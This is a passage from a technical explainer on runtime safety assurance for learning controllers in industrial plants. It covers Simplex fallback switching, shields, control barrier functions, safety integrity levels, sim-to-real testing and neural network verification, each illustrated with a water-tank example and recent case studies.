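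A plant is harder to protect than a list because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes an easier test, which is whether the simple controller could still recover the plant after the command. The switching logic rejects any command that might fail this test and accepts the rest without requiring proof that they are correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

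On the tank, the learning controller is the advanced controller, and the PID loop that holds the level at 7 metres is the baseline. Deciding when to switch is the hard part. Suppose the switching logic checks the level every 15 minutes and the inlet valve takes 6 minutes to shut. With the inlet fully open and the town drawing no water, the level can rise by 25 centimetres before the next check and by up to 10 more while the valve closes. The PID loop must therefore take over at 9.65 metres at the latest. If it took over at 9.95 metres, the tank could overflow even if the loop worked perfectly.

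Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many Simplex designs for assuming that the baseline controller is correct, and they say that skipping its verification forfeits every safety guarantee. Even a conventional controller that has run for decades without trouble needs verification, though operators of old plants may be tempted to skip it. Nearly all of that record comes from ordinary conditions, whereas the switching logic hands over the plant when it is close to a limit, perhaps in a state that the conventional controller would never have entered by itself.

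The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing a model of why the pilot had stopped flying.

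### Which states are safe

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the limits now. The safe set *S* is a part of it that the plant, under a given controller, never leaves:

$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

This property, called forward invariance, means that a plant that starts in the safe set will stay within its limits for as long as that controller runs it.

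A tank level can be within its limits but outside the safe set. The tank's lower limit is 4 metres. Suppose the town draws 140 cubic metres an hour during a three-hour evening peak, while the inlet can supply at most 100. The tank has an area of 100 square metres, so even with the valve fully open, the level falls by 40 centimetres an hour, or 1.2 metres over the whole peak. If the level is 4.5 metres when the peak starts, no controller can keep it from dropping below 4 metres. The safe set at that hour therefore starts at 5.2 metres. Shutting the inlet stops the level from rising, so every level up to the upper limit of 10 metres is safe if the valve shuts at once.

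The safe set depends on the controller as well as the plant. A fallback controller that never opened the valve more than halfway would need an even fuller tank before the peak. The viability kernel is Hobbs and colleagues' term for the largest safe set that any permitted controller could achieve. Engineers can usually prove only a smaller set safe, because their proofs are conservative. The smaller the proven set, the more often the switching logic overrides the learning controller when its commands are safe.

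Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these interruptions by extending the proof while the plant runs. When the switching logic rejects a command, their software works out what state the command would have led to and tries to prove that the baseline controller could have recovered the plant from there. If the proof succeeds, that state is added to the recoverable region and the switching logic will accept the same command next time. If it fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the plant back into the region.

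### Blocking or trimming a single command

Simplex temporarily replaces the learning controller, which is often more than the situation requires. A shield instead acts on single commands. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that, for a plant with a finite number of states, software can compute a shield from a model of the plant and a statement of the limits, using methods from model checking and game theory. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018.

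The computation works backwards from the states that break a limit. Suppose the tank overflows above 10 metres, and its pump raises the level by 1 metre an hour when the town draws nothing. Once started, the pump must run for two hours to protect its motor. A check that looked only one hour ahead would allow the pump to start at 9 metres, because the level would be 10 metres an hour later. But the pump would then have to run for another hour, and the tank would overflow if the town still drew nothing. The shield assumes that demand may always be the worst case, so it marks "10 metres with an hour still to run" as unsafe and forbids starting the pump at any level above 8 metres.

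Plants with continuous quantities need a different tool, the control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a plant that moves continuously according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$:

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

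Here α is an increasing function chosen by the engineer, with α(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the plant is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge itself. For a controller that acts at intervals, the equivalent condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin, so if *h* is zero or more now, it will never fall below zero.

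For the tank, *h* is 10 metres minus the level, so at a level of 9 metres, *h* is 1. With γ = 0.2, *h* must be at least 0.8 an hour later, so the next level may not exceed 9.2 metres. If the learning controller issues a command that would add 0.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.2 metres. A command to add 0.1 metres passes unchanged. In general, the filter sends the permitted command closest to the one the learning controller chose.

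If the learning controller keeps commanding the inlet to fill the tank, the permitted levels at the end of each hour are 9.2, 9.36, 9.49 and 9.59 metres, getting closer to 10 without reaching it. γ determines how early the filter intervenes. The permitted rise in an hour is γ times the distance to the limit, and the inlet can raise the level by at most a metre an hour, so with γ = 0.2 the filter starts trimming commands as soon as the level is above 5 metres. This would slow the cheap overnight filling that the learning controller was installed for. With γ = 0.5, trimming starts at 8 metres, but each step can use up half of the remaining margin.

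### What happens when an assumption fails

The proof that *h* stays positive is short because it assumes that the filter computes the next level correctly and that the valve does what the filter commands. In practice, meeting these assumptions requires a correct model, an accurate estimate of the current state, an actuator strong enough to keep the plant in the safe set, and a fast enough response.

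A wrong model can make the filter fail even if the sensor is perfect. Suppose the filter's model predicts that the town will draw 30 cubic metres an hour, which would lower the level by 0.3 metres, but a closed valve downstream has cut the real draw to zero. The learning controller keeps sending commands to fill the tank from a level of 9 metres.

| Hour | Inflow the filter permits (m³) | Level it predicts (m) | Actual level (m) |
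|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9.20 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 40 | 9.60 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 32 | 9.92 | 10.22 (overflow) |

The filter starts each hour from the true level, but it repeats its mistake about demand, and near the limit the permitted rise is too small to absorb the error. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it, and suggest using a model that includes the uncertainty. The filter could assume, for example, that the town draws nothing. It would permit only 20 cubic metres in the first hour, and the tank could not overflow. On an ordinary night, though, the town would draw its 30 cubic metres, and the level would fall while the learning controller was trying to raise it.

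Physical faults can also make a correct model wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) notes that Simplex was designed to handle software faults, and that a physical failure may change the plant's behavior so much that the original design no longer works. A leaking tank or a worn pump can invalidate the fallback controller's proof just when operators need the fallback.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers for several simulated machines with an override that predicts the machine's next state and switches to a conventional controller if the prediction crosses a threshold. On a cart that balances a pole, the override normally acted in about 0.04 per cent of steps. When they reduced the machine's mass by 30 per cent without updating either the controller or the override, the share rose to about 14 per cent. Every run still finished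 safely, but only because the override intervened more often.

A faulty sensor is harder to notice than a faulty model, because the filter's predictions still match the sensor's readings. If the tank's sensor reads half a metre low, a true level of 9.5 metres appears as 9.0. The filter permits a rise of 0.2 metres, and an hour later the sensor reads 9.2. The tank overflows in the fourth hour, with the sensor reading just under 9.6. If the level could keep rising, the reading would approach 10 metres from below, consistent with the proof, while the true level approached 10.5.

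The actuator can also be too weak. Suppose debris stops the inlet valve from closing fully, so that it always lets in at least 20 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws only 10 at night. The level then rises by 10 centimetres an hour even when the filter commands the valve to shut. Above 9.5 metres, the barrier condition permits only a slower rise, so no available command satisfies it and the filter cannot stop the level from rising. Designers can avoid some such cases by making the override act earlier. Haroon and colleagues set their override's threshold below the angle at which the fallback controller would need more force than its motor could supply. For their pendulum, this left a margin of only 1.9 degrees.

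Delays small enough to overlook can make an override ineffective. In their largest test, Haroon and colleagues simulated a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) whose fallback controller updated every 0.04 seconds. Their proof that the fallback would stabilise the aircraft failed at that rate, because the fallback works only at intervals of up to about 0.037 seconds. At 0.04 seconds, the simplified equations predict that a deviation will eventually grow by about 19 per cent with every update, doubling in roughly a sixth of a second. The trained controller flew safely in every condition they tried and never triggered the override. They rightly describe this as a property of the trained policy in the tested conditions, with no guarantee outside them. If the override had triggered, it would have handed control to a fallback that could not stabilise the aircraft.

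### When the filter cannot see the whole state

No filter has access to the exact state of a real plant, so we need to know how much uncertainty a guarantee can tolerate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper with theorems but no experiments, gives a fairly precise answer. It also identifies a common way of building filters that does not deliver what it appears to.

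The faulty method is to test each proposed command separately. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous commands, which may sound acceptable. Many controllers respond to a rejection by trying another command. If every candidate is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

If a filter wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe command passes is 40 per cent for ten candidates and 92 per cent for fifty. A controller that retries after each rejection therefore raises the risk, even if it isn't designed to defeat the filter. Retrying would not raise the risk if the errors all occurred together, but few designers could show that they do. BCOOLER's internal check tested candidates individually in this way.

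Wan and colleagues prove that a filter's guarantee can hold for every possible controller only if the filter certifies the whole set of permitted commands at once. The filter starts with the range of states that the measurements cannot rule out, and permits only commands that are safe in all of them. If the tank's level could be anywhere between 8.8 and 9.2 metres, a command must be safe at 9.2, which limits the permitted rise to 0.16 metres. They observe that better measurements make this design less restrictive instead of safer, since a narrower range of possible levels allows a larger rise.

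The probability of breaking a limit during a whole period of operation is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated range, ε is the chance of an error in choosing the permitted set at each step, and η is the risk left in the engineers' proof about the plant and its fallback. If the permitted set comes from plain arithmetic, as it does for the tank, every ε is zero. The bound also requires that the learning controller has no other route to the actuators. Under these conditions, engineers can retrain or replace the learning controller without repeating the safety argument. An operator still has to find believable values for Γ and η, and this can go wrong in simple ways. If a plant has 13 independent measurements, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval, the chance that all 13 intervals are right at the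 same time is only 51 per cent.

Another of their theorems sets a limit that no filter can beat. Imagine two states of the tank that call for different decisions. In one, the sensor is healthy and adding water is safe. In the other, the sensor has stuck and adding water will cause an overflow. Let β be the chance that the filter refuses to add water in the safe state, α the chance that it permits a dangerous command in the other, and δ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the available data can tell the two states apart. Then

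$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If the data look the same in both states, δ is zero. A filter that permits filling 90 per cent of the time when it is safe will then also permit it 90 per cent of the time when it is unsafe, whatever software it uses. A second sensor that nearly always detects the fault might raise δ to 0.95, and α and β could then both be small.

Wan and colleagues do not conclude that partly observed plants are unsafe to run. Engineers can sometimes show in advance that the dangerous state cannot arise. Otherwise, the filter can hand over to the fallback controller or allow only commands that are safe in both states. For the tank, one such command is to leave the valve shut, which works for a few hours, until the town needs water.

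### Extending the guarantee to larger plants

Computing a safe set in advance is easy for a tank whose only variable is its level. The usual method divides the range of each variable into grid points and checks every combination. With 100 points per variable, the tank needs 100 checks, and a plant with ten variables needs 10²⁰. A distillation column has hundreds of variables, which produce far too many combinations to check.

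Yun and colleagues avoid the grid by computing only the part of the safe set that matters at the moment. Engineers prove that a simple controller can hold the plant inside a small region *B* around its normal operating point. A backup policy has the job of steering the plant back to *B* from further away. Before each command, software simulates the backup policy from the current state *x* for a time *T*. The plant is in a usable safe set if

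$$\Phi(x,T) \in B \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(x,t) \text{ satisfies every limit for all } t \in [0,T]$$

where Φ(*x*, *t*) is the simulated state after time *t*. The filter then permits only commands that keep such a way back open. The backup policy can itself be a neural network and needs no proof of its own, since the simulation shows directly whether it works from the current state. A poor backup policy merely makes the set smaller.

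The test used a simulated quadrotor described by ten variables. Its task was to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, which would have broken the 3-metre ceiling. The filtered policy stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test runs. Learning the backup policy, instead of designing it by hand, raised the share of relevant states from which the aircraft could recover from 60 to 84 per cent. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.82 with two walls added, which is more than fast enough for any chiller or water tank.

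When the researchers trained the policy with the filter in place and then removed the filter, the share of safe runs fell from 100 per cent to zero. The policy had learned to push towards the forbidden part of the loop, relying on the filter to hold it back. This is a sensible strategy as long as the filter works, and a policy trained without the filter and filtered afterwards tracked the loop 41 to 45 per cent worse. But the drop to zero deserves more attention than the perfect score, because it shows that a policy trained with the filter offers no safety of its own if the filter fails.

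The method needs a simulation that matches the real plant, which BCOOLER's engineers did not have. Yun and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and free of random disturbance, a fair approximation for a small aircraft indoors. The 2026 work has therefore greatly reduced the computing problem, but it has done much less to reduce the need for an accurate model.

### A filter on a simulated power grid

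Power grids are a natural test for filters because one bad switching decision can overload a line and start a cascade. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) compared a learned policy with and without a filter in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. The controller could disconnect a single line or do nothing. Before each action, the filter simulated one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98 per cent of its thermal limit, the filter blocked the action and the controller did nothing. Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

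Malik ran 30 trials on a small grid under normal conditions and 20 in which a line failed at the start. In the table, a peak loading of 1 means the busiest line reached its thermal limit.

| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Policy without filter | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal | Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
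| Normal | Policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Line failure | Policy without filter | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line failure | Policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line failure | Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Under normal conditions, the policy combined with the filter did best, and the filter with random actions did worst. The filter blocked actions that looked dangerous one step ahead, but random actions did nothing to keep the grid healthy over a longer time. After a line failure, adding the filter tripled the survival time of the plain policy. A two-level policy, in which the learned part chooses broad goals for the grid's layout, survived every run and rarely needed the filter.

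The results do not support Malik's description of the filter as enforcing safety as a hard rule, whatever the policy does. With the filter on, the plain policy's peak loading after a line failure averaged 1.14, well above the limit, and many of its runs ended early. This is most likely because doing nothing is not a verified fallback. When a line has just failed and its neighbours are overloaded, vetoing a bad action leaves them overloaded. In Simplex terms, the filter had switching logic but no proof that the plant was still recoverable. Because the filter looks only one step ahead, it would also miss problems that develop more slowly, as with the tank's two-hour pump. Malik lists longer prediction as future work.

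The results are even less favourable to the filter on a larger grid, on which the policies had never trained. Every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy without a filter. That policy's peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the version Malik calls filter-only, which had 18.8 vetoes a run, and 0.87 for the combination. The 0.01 difference between the combination and the unfiltered policy could easily be chance.

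The filter also had a perfect model, because it made its predictions with the same simulator that produced the outcomes. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast approximation. The preprint defines the filter-only version in two incompatible ways, once with random actions and once with a trained policy, so the larger test does not show clearly what the filter contributed. The test is good evidence that a policy and a filter work better together than either does alone on a small simulated grid, but it provides little evidence about how often a filtered controller would black out a city.

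### Independent protection and how often the plant needs it

A software filter can fail along with the controller it supervises, because both may run on the same network or read the same faulty sensor. High-hazard plants therefore also rely on safety instrumented systems. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and, as far as possible, from each other. In the tank example, this means restoring the independent shut-off valve, set to close at 9.5 metres.

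IEC 61511 is the international standard for independent protective systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical works. If the plant needs a protective function no more than once a year, the standard grades that function in bands by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails at most about |
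|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 time in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 |

The probability depends on maintenance as well as the equipment. A shut-off valve that almost never moves can seize without anyone noticing. If such hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.01 a year and staff test the valve once a year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average. The valve is then out of action 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, which puts it in level 2. Testing it every six months would halve that fraction.

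A demand is an occasion on which the protection has to act because everything before it has failed to keep the plant in bounds. The frequency of the harmful event is

$$\text{hazard frequency} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{probability of failure on demand}$$

Suppose the tank under its old PID loop reached 9.5 metres once in ten years. With a failure probability of 0.005, it would overflow 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. If a learning controller brings the level to 9.5 metres once a year, the tank would overflow 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years, with the same valve and the same maintenance. The valve would still belong to level 2 and pass every inspection, but the tank would overflow ten times as often. To restore the original overflow rate, the operator would need a failure probability of 0.0005, which is level 3 and usually requires duplicate sensors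 and valves.

The formula overestimates overflows when demands are frequent. At ten demands a year, it would give 0.05 overflows a year, but the valve develops a fault only once in a hundred years and cannot cause overflows more often than that. Above one demand a year, IEC 61511 therefore grades a function by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

A learning controller can raise the demand rate without anyone intending it. The most profitable operating point is often near a limit, as it sometimes was for BCOOLER. For example, a controller that uses cheap electricity to fill a tank at night will get the tank as full as possible by dawn. If it operates closer to the limit than the old controller did, it can use up the protection's margin even though every command it issues stays within its permitted range.

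A filter placed in front of the valve lowers the demand rate, but it can also hide the change. Suppose the learning controller issues ten commands a year that would bring the level to 9.5 metres, and the filter misses one in a hundred. The demand rate on the valve is then one in ten years, the same as under the PID loop. Now suppose a retrained policy relies on the filter, like the quadrotor policy that was safe only with its filter on, and issues a hundred such commands a year. The demand rate rises to one a year, even though the filter still misses only one command in a hundred.

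The calculation also assumes that the filter and the valve fail independently. If they shared a level sensor, and a stuck reading caused every miss by the filter, the valve would fail each time the filter did. Ten dangerous commands a year would then cause an overflow every ten years instead of every 2,000.

Even a filter that works perfectly can create demands on the shut-off valve if the filter's limit is set too high. The tank's barrier function enforces a 10-metre limit, so it lets the level pass 9.5 metres in the fourth hour of filling, which trips the valve. The filter needs a limit some way below the valve's trip point, perhaps 9 metres, although this loses the operator a little storage.

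Operators cannot easily detect a higher demand rate by counting demands. A year without one is likely if the true rate is one in ten years, and still happens more than a third of the time if the rate is one a year. They can detect a change much sooner from the filter's log. In Malik's line-failure trials, the filter vetoed the plain policy 23.6 times a run and the two-level policy once in four runs. An operator could see that difference long before either policy caused a demand on a real shut-off valve.

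## Testing and proof before the controller runs the plant

Operators want to know how a policy behaves before it controls any equipment. Engineers usually test the policy in a simulator first, then give it more access to the real plant in stages. They can also try to prove that a trained network will never issue certain commands. Both approaches depend heavily on a model of the plant, and a model that is accurate under the old controller can be misleading under the new one.

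### Building the simulator

A simulator is a program that computes how the plant would respond to each command. Engineers write equations for the tank, the pipes and the valve, and then calibrate the simulator by adjusting the parameters they don't know, θ, until its output matches recorded measurements:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_t \big(y_t - \hat{y}_t(\theta)\big)^2$$

Here *y* is the measured level at each time and ŷ is the simulated one. The simulator also serves as a sandbox, with no connection to the real valve, so a policy can flood the simulated tank ten thousand times as it learns without flooding the real one. Only the trained weights, the numbers that define the network, go to the plant afterwards.

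A simulator can match the records closely and still be seriously wrong. Suppose the calibration data all come from hours when the inlet was fully open, letting in 100 cubic metres an hour while the town drew 70. The level rose by 0.3 metres an hour. A simulator with an inflow of 90 and a draw of 60 produces the same rise, so the data can't show that its flows are wrong. A learning controller then plans to shut the inlet for four expensive hours, starting from 6.5 metres. The simulated level falls to 4.1 metres, just above the 4-metre limit, but the real one falls to 3.7. Shutting the inlet for an hour during calibration would have revealed the error, if the operator had allowed it.

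Larger plants add practical obstacles. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that manufacturers often don't disclose how a machine's built-in controller works. Plants also change through gradual wear or new components, and each change may require recalibrating the simulator and retraining the policy. Detailed models can also run slowly because they have to simulate both gradual heating and sudden switching.

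### Training in the simulator

The great advantage of simulated training is the amount of experience it provides. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller in a simulated copy of a three-storey house, using data from Madrid's climate station. Every half hour, the controller set the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and opened or closed the valve of each heating circuit. It trained for 200 simulated heating seasons, which would have taken 200 years in the real house.

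Engineers can also vary the simulated plant so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact set of conditions. Manjavacas and colleagues added random changes to the weather and the occupants' temperature settings. In a preliminary study on a simpler simulated house, they made the insulation, windows and airtightness worse than in training. The average departure from the comfort range stayed near 0.1°C in most of these tests and reached about 0.5°C in the worst, with higher energy use. The same technique could expose the tank controller to a stuck sensor or a burst main.

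These tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. The simulated house did not include anyone showering with the bathroom door open. When this happened in the real house, humidity readings went well outside the range the policy had trained on, and Manjavacas and colleagues had to extend the model to reproduce the effect.

Training can also make a simulator's errors matter more, because the optimiser's curse now applies to a whole policy instead of a single command. An error about some rare way of running the plant can be harmless until the controller is rewarded in simulation for running it that way and learns to do so.

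### From recorded data to closed loop

After simulation, the easiest check is to replay recorded data. Engineers feed old plant measurements into the policy and compare its commands with those the plant received. They can find commands that no operator would accept, large jumps between steps, and bad reactions to a missing or frozen reading. BCOOLER's engineers similarly used recorded situations to test their networks' predictions.

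Replay can't show what the plant would have done under the new policy. Suppose the policy agrees with the recorded command in 90 per cent of hours, and the disagreements are independent. Only 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent, of recorded days then contain no disagreement. On every other day, the record after the first disagreement describes a tank in a different state from the one the policy would have produced. Statistical methods can give more weight to the stretches that agree, but they have no data on commands the old controller never tried.

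Next, the policy can run alongside the operators without controlling the plant. It receives live measurements and computes commands on schedule, but nobody carries them out. This tests the sensor connections and computing time, and exposes the policy to a range of live data that a cleaned-up historical file may not represent. If the new controller also predicts the plant's response, engineers can compare its predictions with how the plant responds to the old controller's commands.

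The weakness of this stage is that the old controller still corrects the plant. At 2 a.m. the tank policy sets a target of 8.5 metres, but the PID loop keeps the level at 7. At 3 a.m. the level is still 7 metres, and the policy sets the same target again. The policy could run like this for a year without being tested on a tank at 8.5 metres.

The Madrid house shows the value of first running a controller without authority over the equipment, even though Manjavacas and colleagues describe going straight from the simulator to live control. Two of the measurements used in simulation turned out to be unavailable in the house, and they had to retrain the controller without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight also differed substantially from the simulator's weather file. A week of passive running would probably have revealed these problems, but it would have missed the most troublesome hardware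 fault because the controller would not have been sending commands. The valves' wireless relays sat in a metal enclosure that weakened the signal. When a relay lost its connection, its valve could miss a command and stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later.

In the next stage, the policy recommends setpoints and an operator approves or rejects them. Phaidra's controller at the Merck site spent its first month this way. The plant now responds to some of the policy's commands, so engineers can compare the results with the simulator's predictions. But those results reflect the operators' judgement as well as the policy. If operators reject one recommendation in fifty, a good month doesn't show that the policy is safe alone, because once the approval step ends, the plant will receive the commands they would have rejected. The rejected recommendations therefore deserve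 the closest study. Approval also slows the control loop, so a policy that works when someone enters its setpoints every hour may behave differently when it acts every three minutes.

Closed-loop control is the only stage in which the policy must deal with the effects of all its own commands, but a short trial covers only the conditions that happen to occur. The Madrid controller ran the occupied house from 24 March to 5 April 2026, and temperatures stayed largely within the comfort range, with brief excursions of less than 1°C above it in one bathroom zone. In the simulated winter, its worst failures came in the coldest months, which the live trial did not cover, when one bedroom fell as much as 2°C below the lower limit. During the live trial, spring sunshine provided much of the heat, the occupants sometimes changed the settings themselves, and no conventional controller ran in the house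 for comparison. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, a building-equipment company, and the controller is meant as a commercial product. They fairly describe the trial as a demonstration that the whole chain works.

### The ETA Research Factory

A trial at the ETA Research Factory, a test plant at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was more informative because a conventional controller ran the same equipment under similar conditions. The factory's high-temperature heating network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a gas boiler. An active storage tank can take in or release heat on command, and a buffer tank sits between the heat sources and the users. The network must supply water at 70°C during production and 55°C when it is only heating the building.

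Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of four devices (two generators, the boiler and the active storage), which gives 81 combinations. A rule kept each generator running for at least three hours once started, so some combinations were unavailable. A PLC still controlled the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer left its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the PLC returned control to the conventional rules until the temperature was back in range.

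The policy learned in a simulator that its engineers had carefully calibrated. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues had earlier compared a version of the simulator with the real network for 24 hours under the conventional controller. It underestimated electricity consumption by 13.3 per cent and gas consumption by 11.6 per cent. The version used in the deployment had errors of 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas over two days. Several calibrated parameters were at the edge of the range the engineers allowed, which suggests that the calibration was compensating for something missing from the model or for faulty measurements.

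Lademann and colleagues report the following results for 90 simulated days and for three real days under each controller.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
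| Mean generator running time per start (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut the cost by 18 per cent and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real plant, it cost about 4 per cent more than the rules, its temperature shortfall was three times as large, and its total reward was about three times as bad. Only its emissions remained lower, and by much less than in simulation.

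The rules' shortfall was 1.1 K in both settings. An engineer who validated the simulator by running the conventional controller, as the earlier test did, would have had good reason to trust the simulated supply temperatures. The large error appeared only when a different policy ran the plant.

The policy had also learned an odd strategy of keeping the active storage on permanently, switching often between charging and discharging, and never using the second generator. Lademann and colleagues explain that constant use of the storage gives the network more thermal inertia, so temperatures change more slowly and operation is more stable. But the strategy does not exploit changes in the electricity price, which was one reason for having the storage.

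They attribute this mainly to three related design choices. The policy received no forecasts of demand or prices, so it had little basis on which to prepare for a cheap or expensive period. The reward weights, together with the delay before stored heat yields a benefit, may have done too little to encourage long-term savings. The discount factor also gave later rewards too little weight. These are faults in how the engineers set the task, and they were visible in the simulator, where the policy also cycled the storage. Anyone who had looked at the simulated commands as well as the 18 per cent saving could have seen the idle generator before the policy controlled the plant.

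The reason the water was so much colder on the real network is less clear. Water in the storage tanks forms layers of different temperatures, and three temperature sensors per tank are too few to determine how much heat it holds. A policy that uses the storage all the time may well be more affected by errors in the storage model than the rules are, but Lademann and colleagues did not test this separately.

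The fallback rules take over when the middle of the buffer cools to 45°C. The supply temperature can be several degrees below target, which is poor service, while the middle of the buffer is still far above that threshold. Lademann and colleagues don't report how often the fallback acted. Their results include any time it was in control, so they reflect the policy and the fallback together.

The study was very small, with only three days per controller on one research plant. The policy had trained on seven-day episodes because demand differs between weekdays and weekends, but the real runs didn't cover a full week. They also began from different storage temperatures. These differences could easily explain a 0.3 cent gap in cost. It is harder to attribute a tripled shortfall to them, and the fact that an 18 per cent saving disappeared is a strong warning for anyone whose evidence is entirely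 simulated.

The deployment comes from a broader comparison, *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, and two people worked on both papers. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published the comparison's data in *Supplementary Material*. The data also cover simulated and real runs under model predictive control and under a market-based controller, so other engineers can check whether the gap between simulation and plant is specific to reinforcement learning.

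### Proving what a network can output

Simulations and trials cover the cases that someone tries. Formal verification aims to cover every case in a stated range. An engineer writes down a range of inputs *B* and a property that must hold throughout it, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put in the form

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in B$$

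To require that a setpoint never reach 8.6 metres, for example, the engineer lets *F* be 8.6 minus the network's output.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. An invented tank controller with a single such unit might choose its setpoint, in metres, as

$$s = 7 + \text{ReLU}(2x - y) - x$$

where *x* and *y* are two measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest way to bound the output is to push the ranges through one operation at a time. Since 2*x* lies in [0, 2] and *y* in [0, 1], 2*x* − *y* lies in [−1, 2]. The ReLU unit turns the negative part into zero, so its output lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting *x* gives [−1, 2], and the setpoint must be between 6 and 9 metres.

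These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property. The true maximum is 8 metres, and reaching 9 would require *x* to be 1 inside the ReLU unit and 0 outside it at the same time.

Li and colleagues' verifier avoids much of this waste by keeping *x* and *y* as symbols and enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then

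$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

for any α between 0 and 1. Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 2, so the upper line is ⅔(2*x* − *y* + 1). Subtracting *x* leaves (*x* − 2*y* + 2)/3, which is at most 1. With α = ½, the lower line minus *x* is −*y*/2, which is at least −0.5. The setpoint therefore lies between 6.5 and 8 metres, which happens to be the exact range, and the property holds.

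If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier splits the input range and bounds each part separately. Splitting *x* at 0.5 tightens even the crude method's bounds. The setpoint is then at most 8 metres in the lower half and 8.5 in the upper half, so one split proves that it never reaches 8.6. Harder problems need many more splits. The program can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, and it also searches for an input that would disprove the property. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

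A proof that the setpoint stays below 8.6 metres adds little, because a PLC can enforce that limit with one comparison. Verification is more useful for properties that relate commands to conditions in the plant, such as never commanding a higher level when the tank is nearly full and demand is falling.

The historical case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a very large table, and researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units, to reproduce the table in much less memory. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification program that could prove properties of these networks. They used it to prove, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The networks are still a standard test and were among the benchmarks in *The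 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

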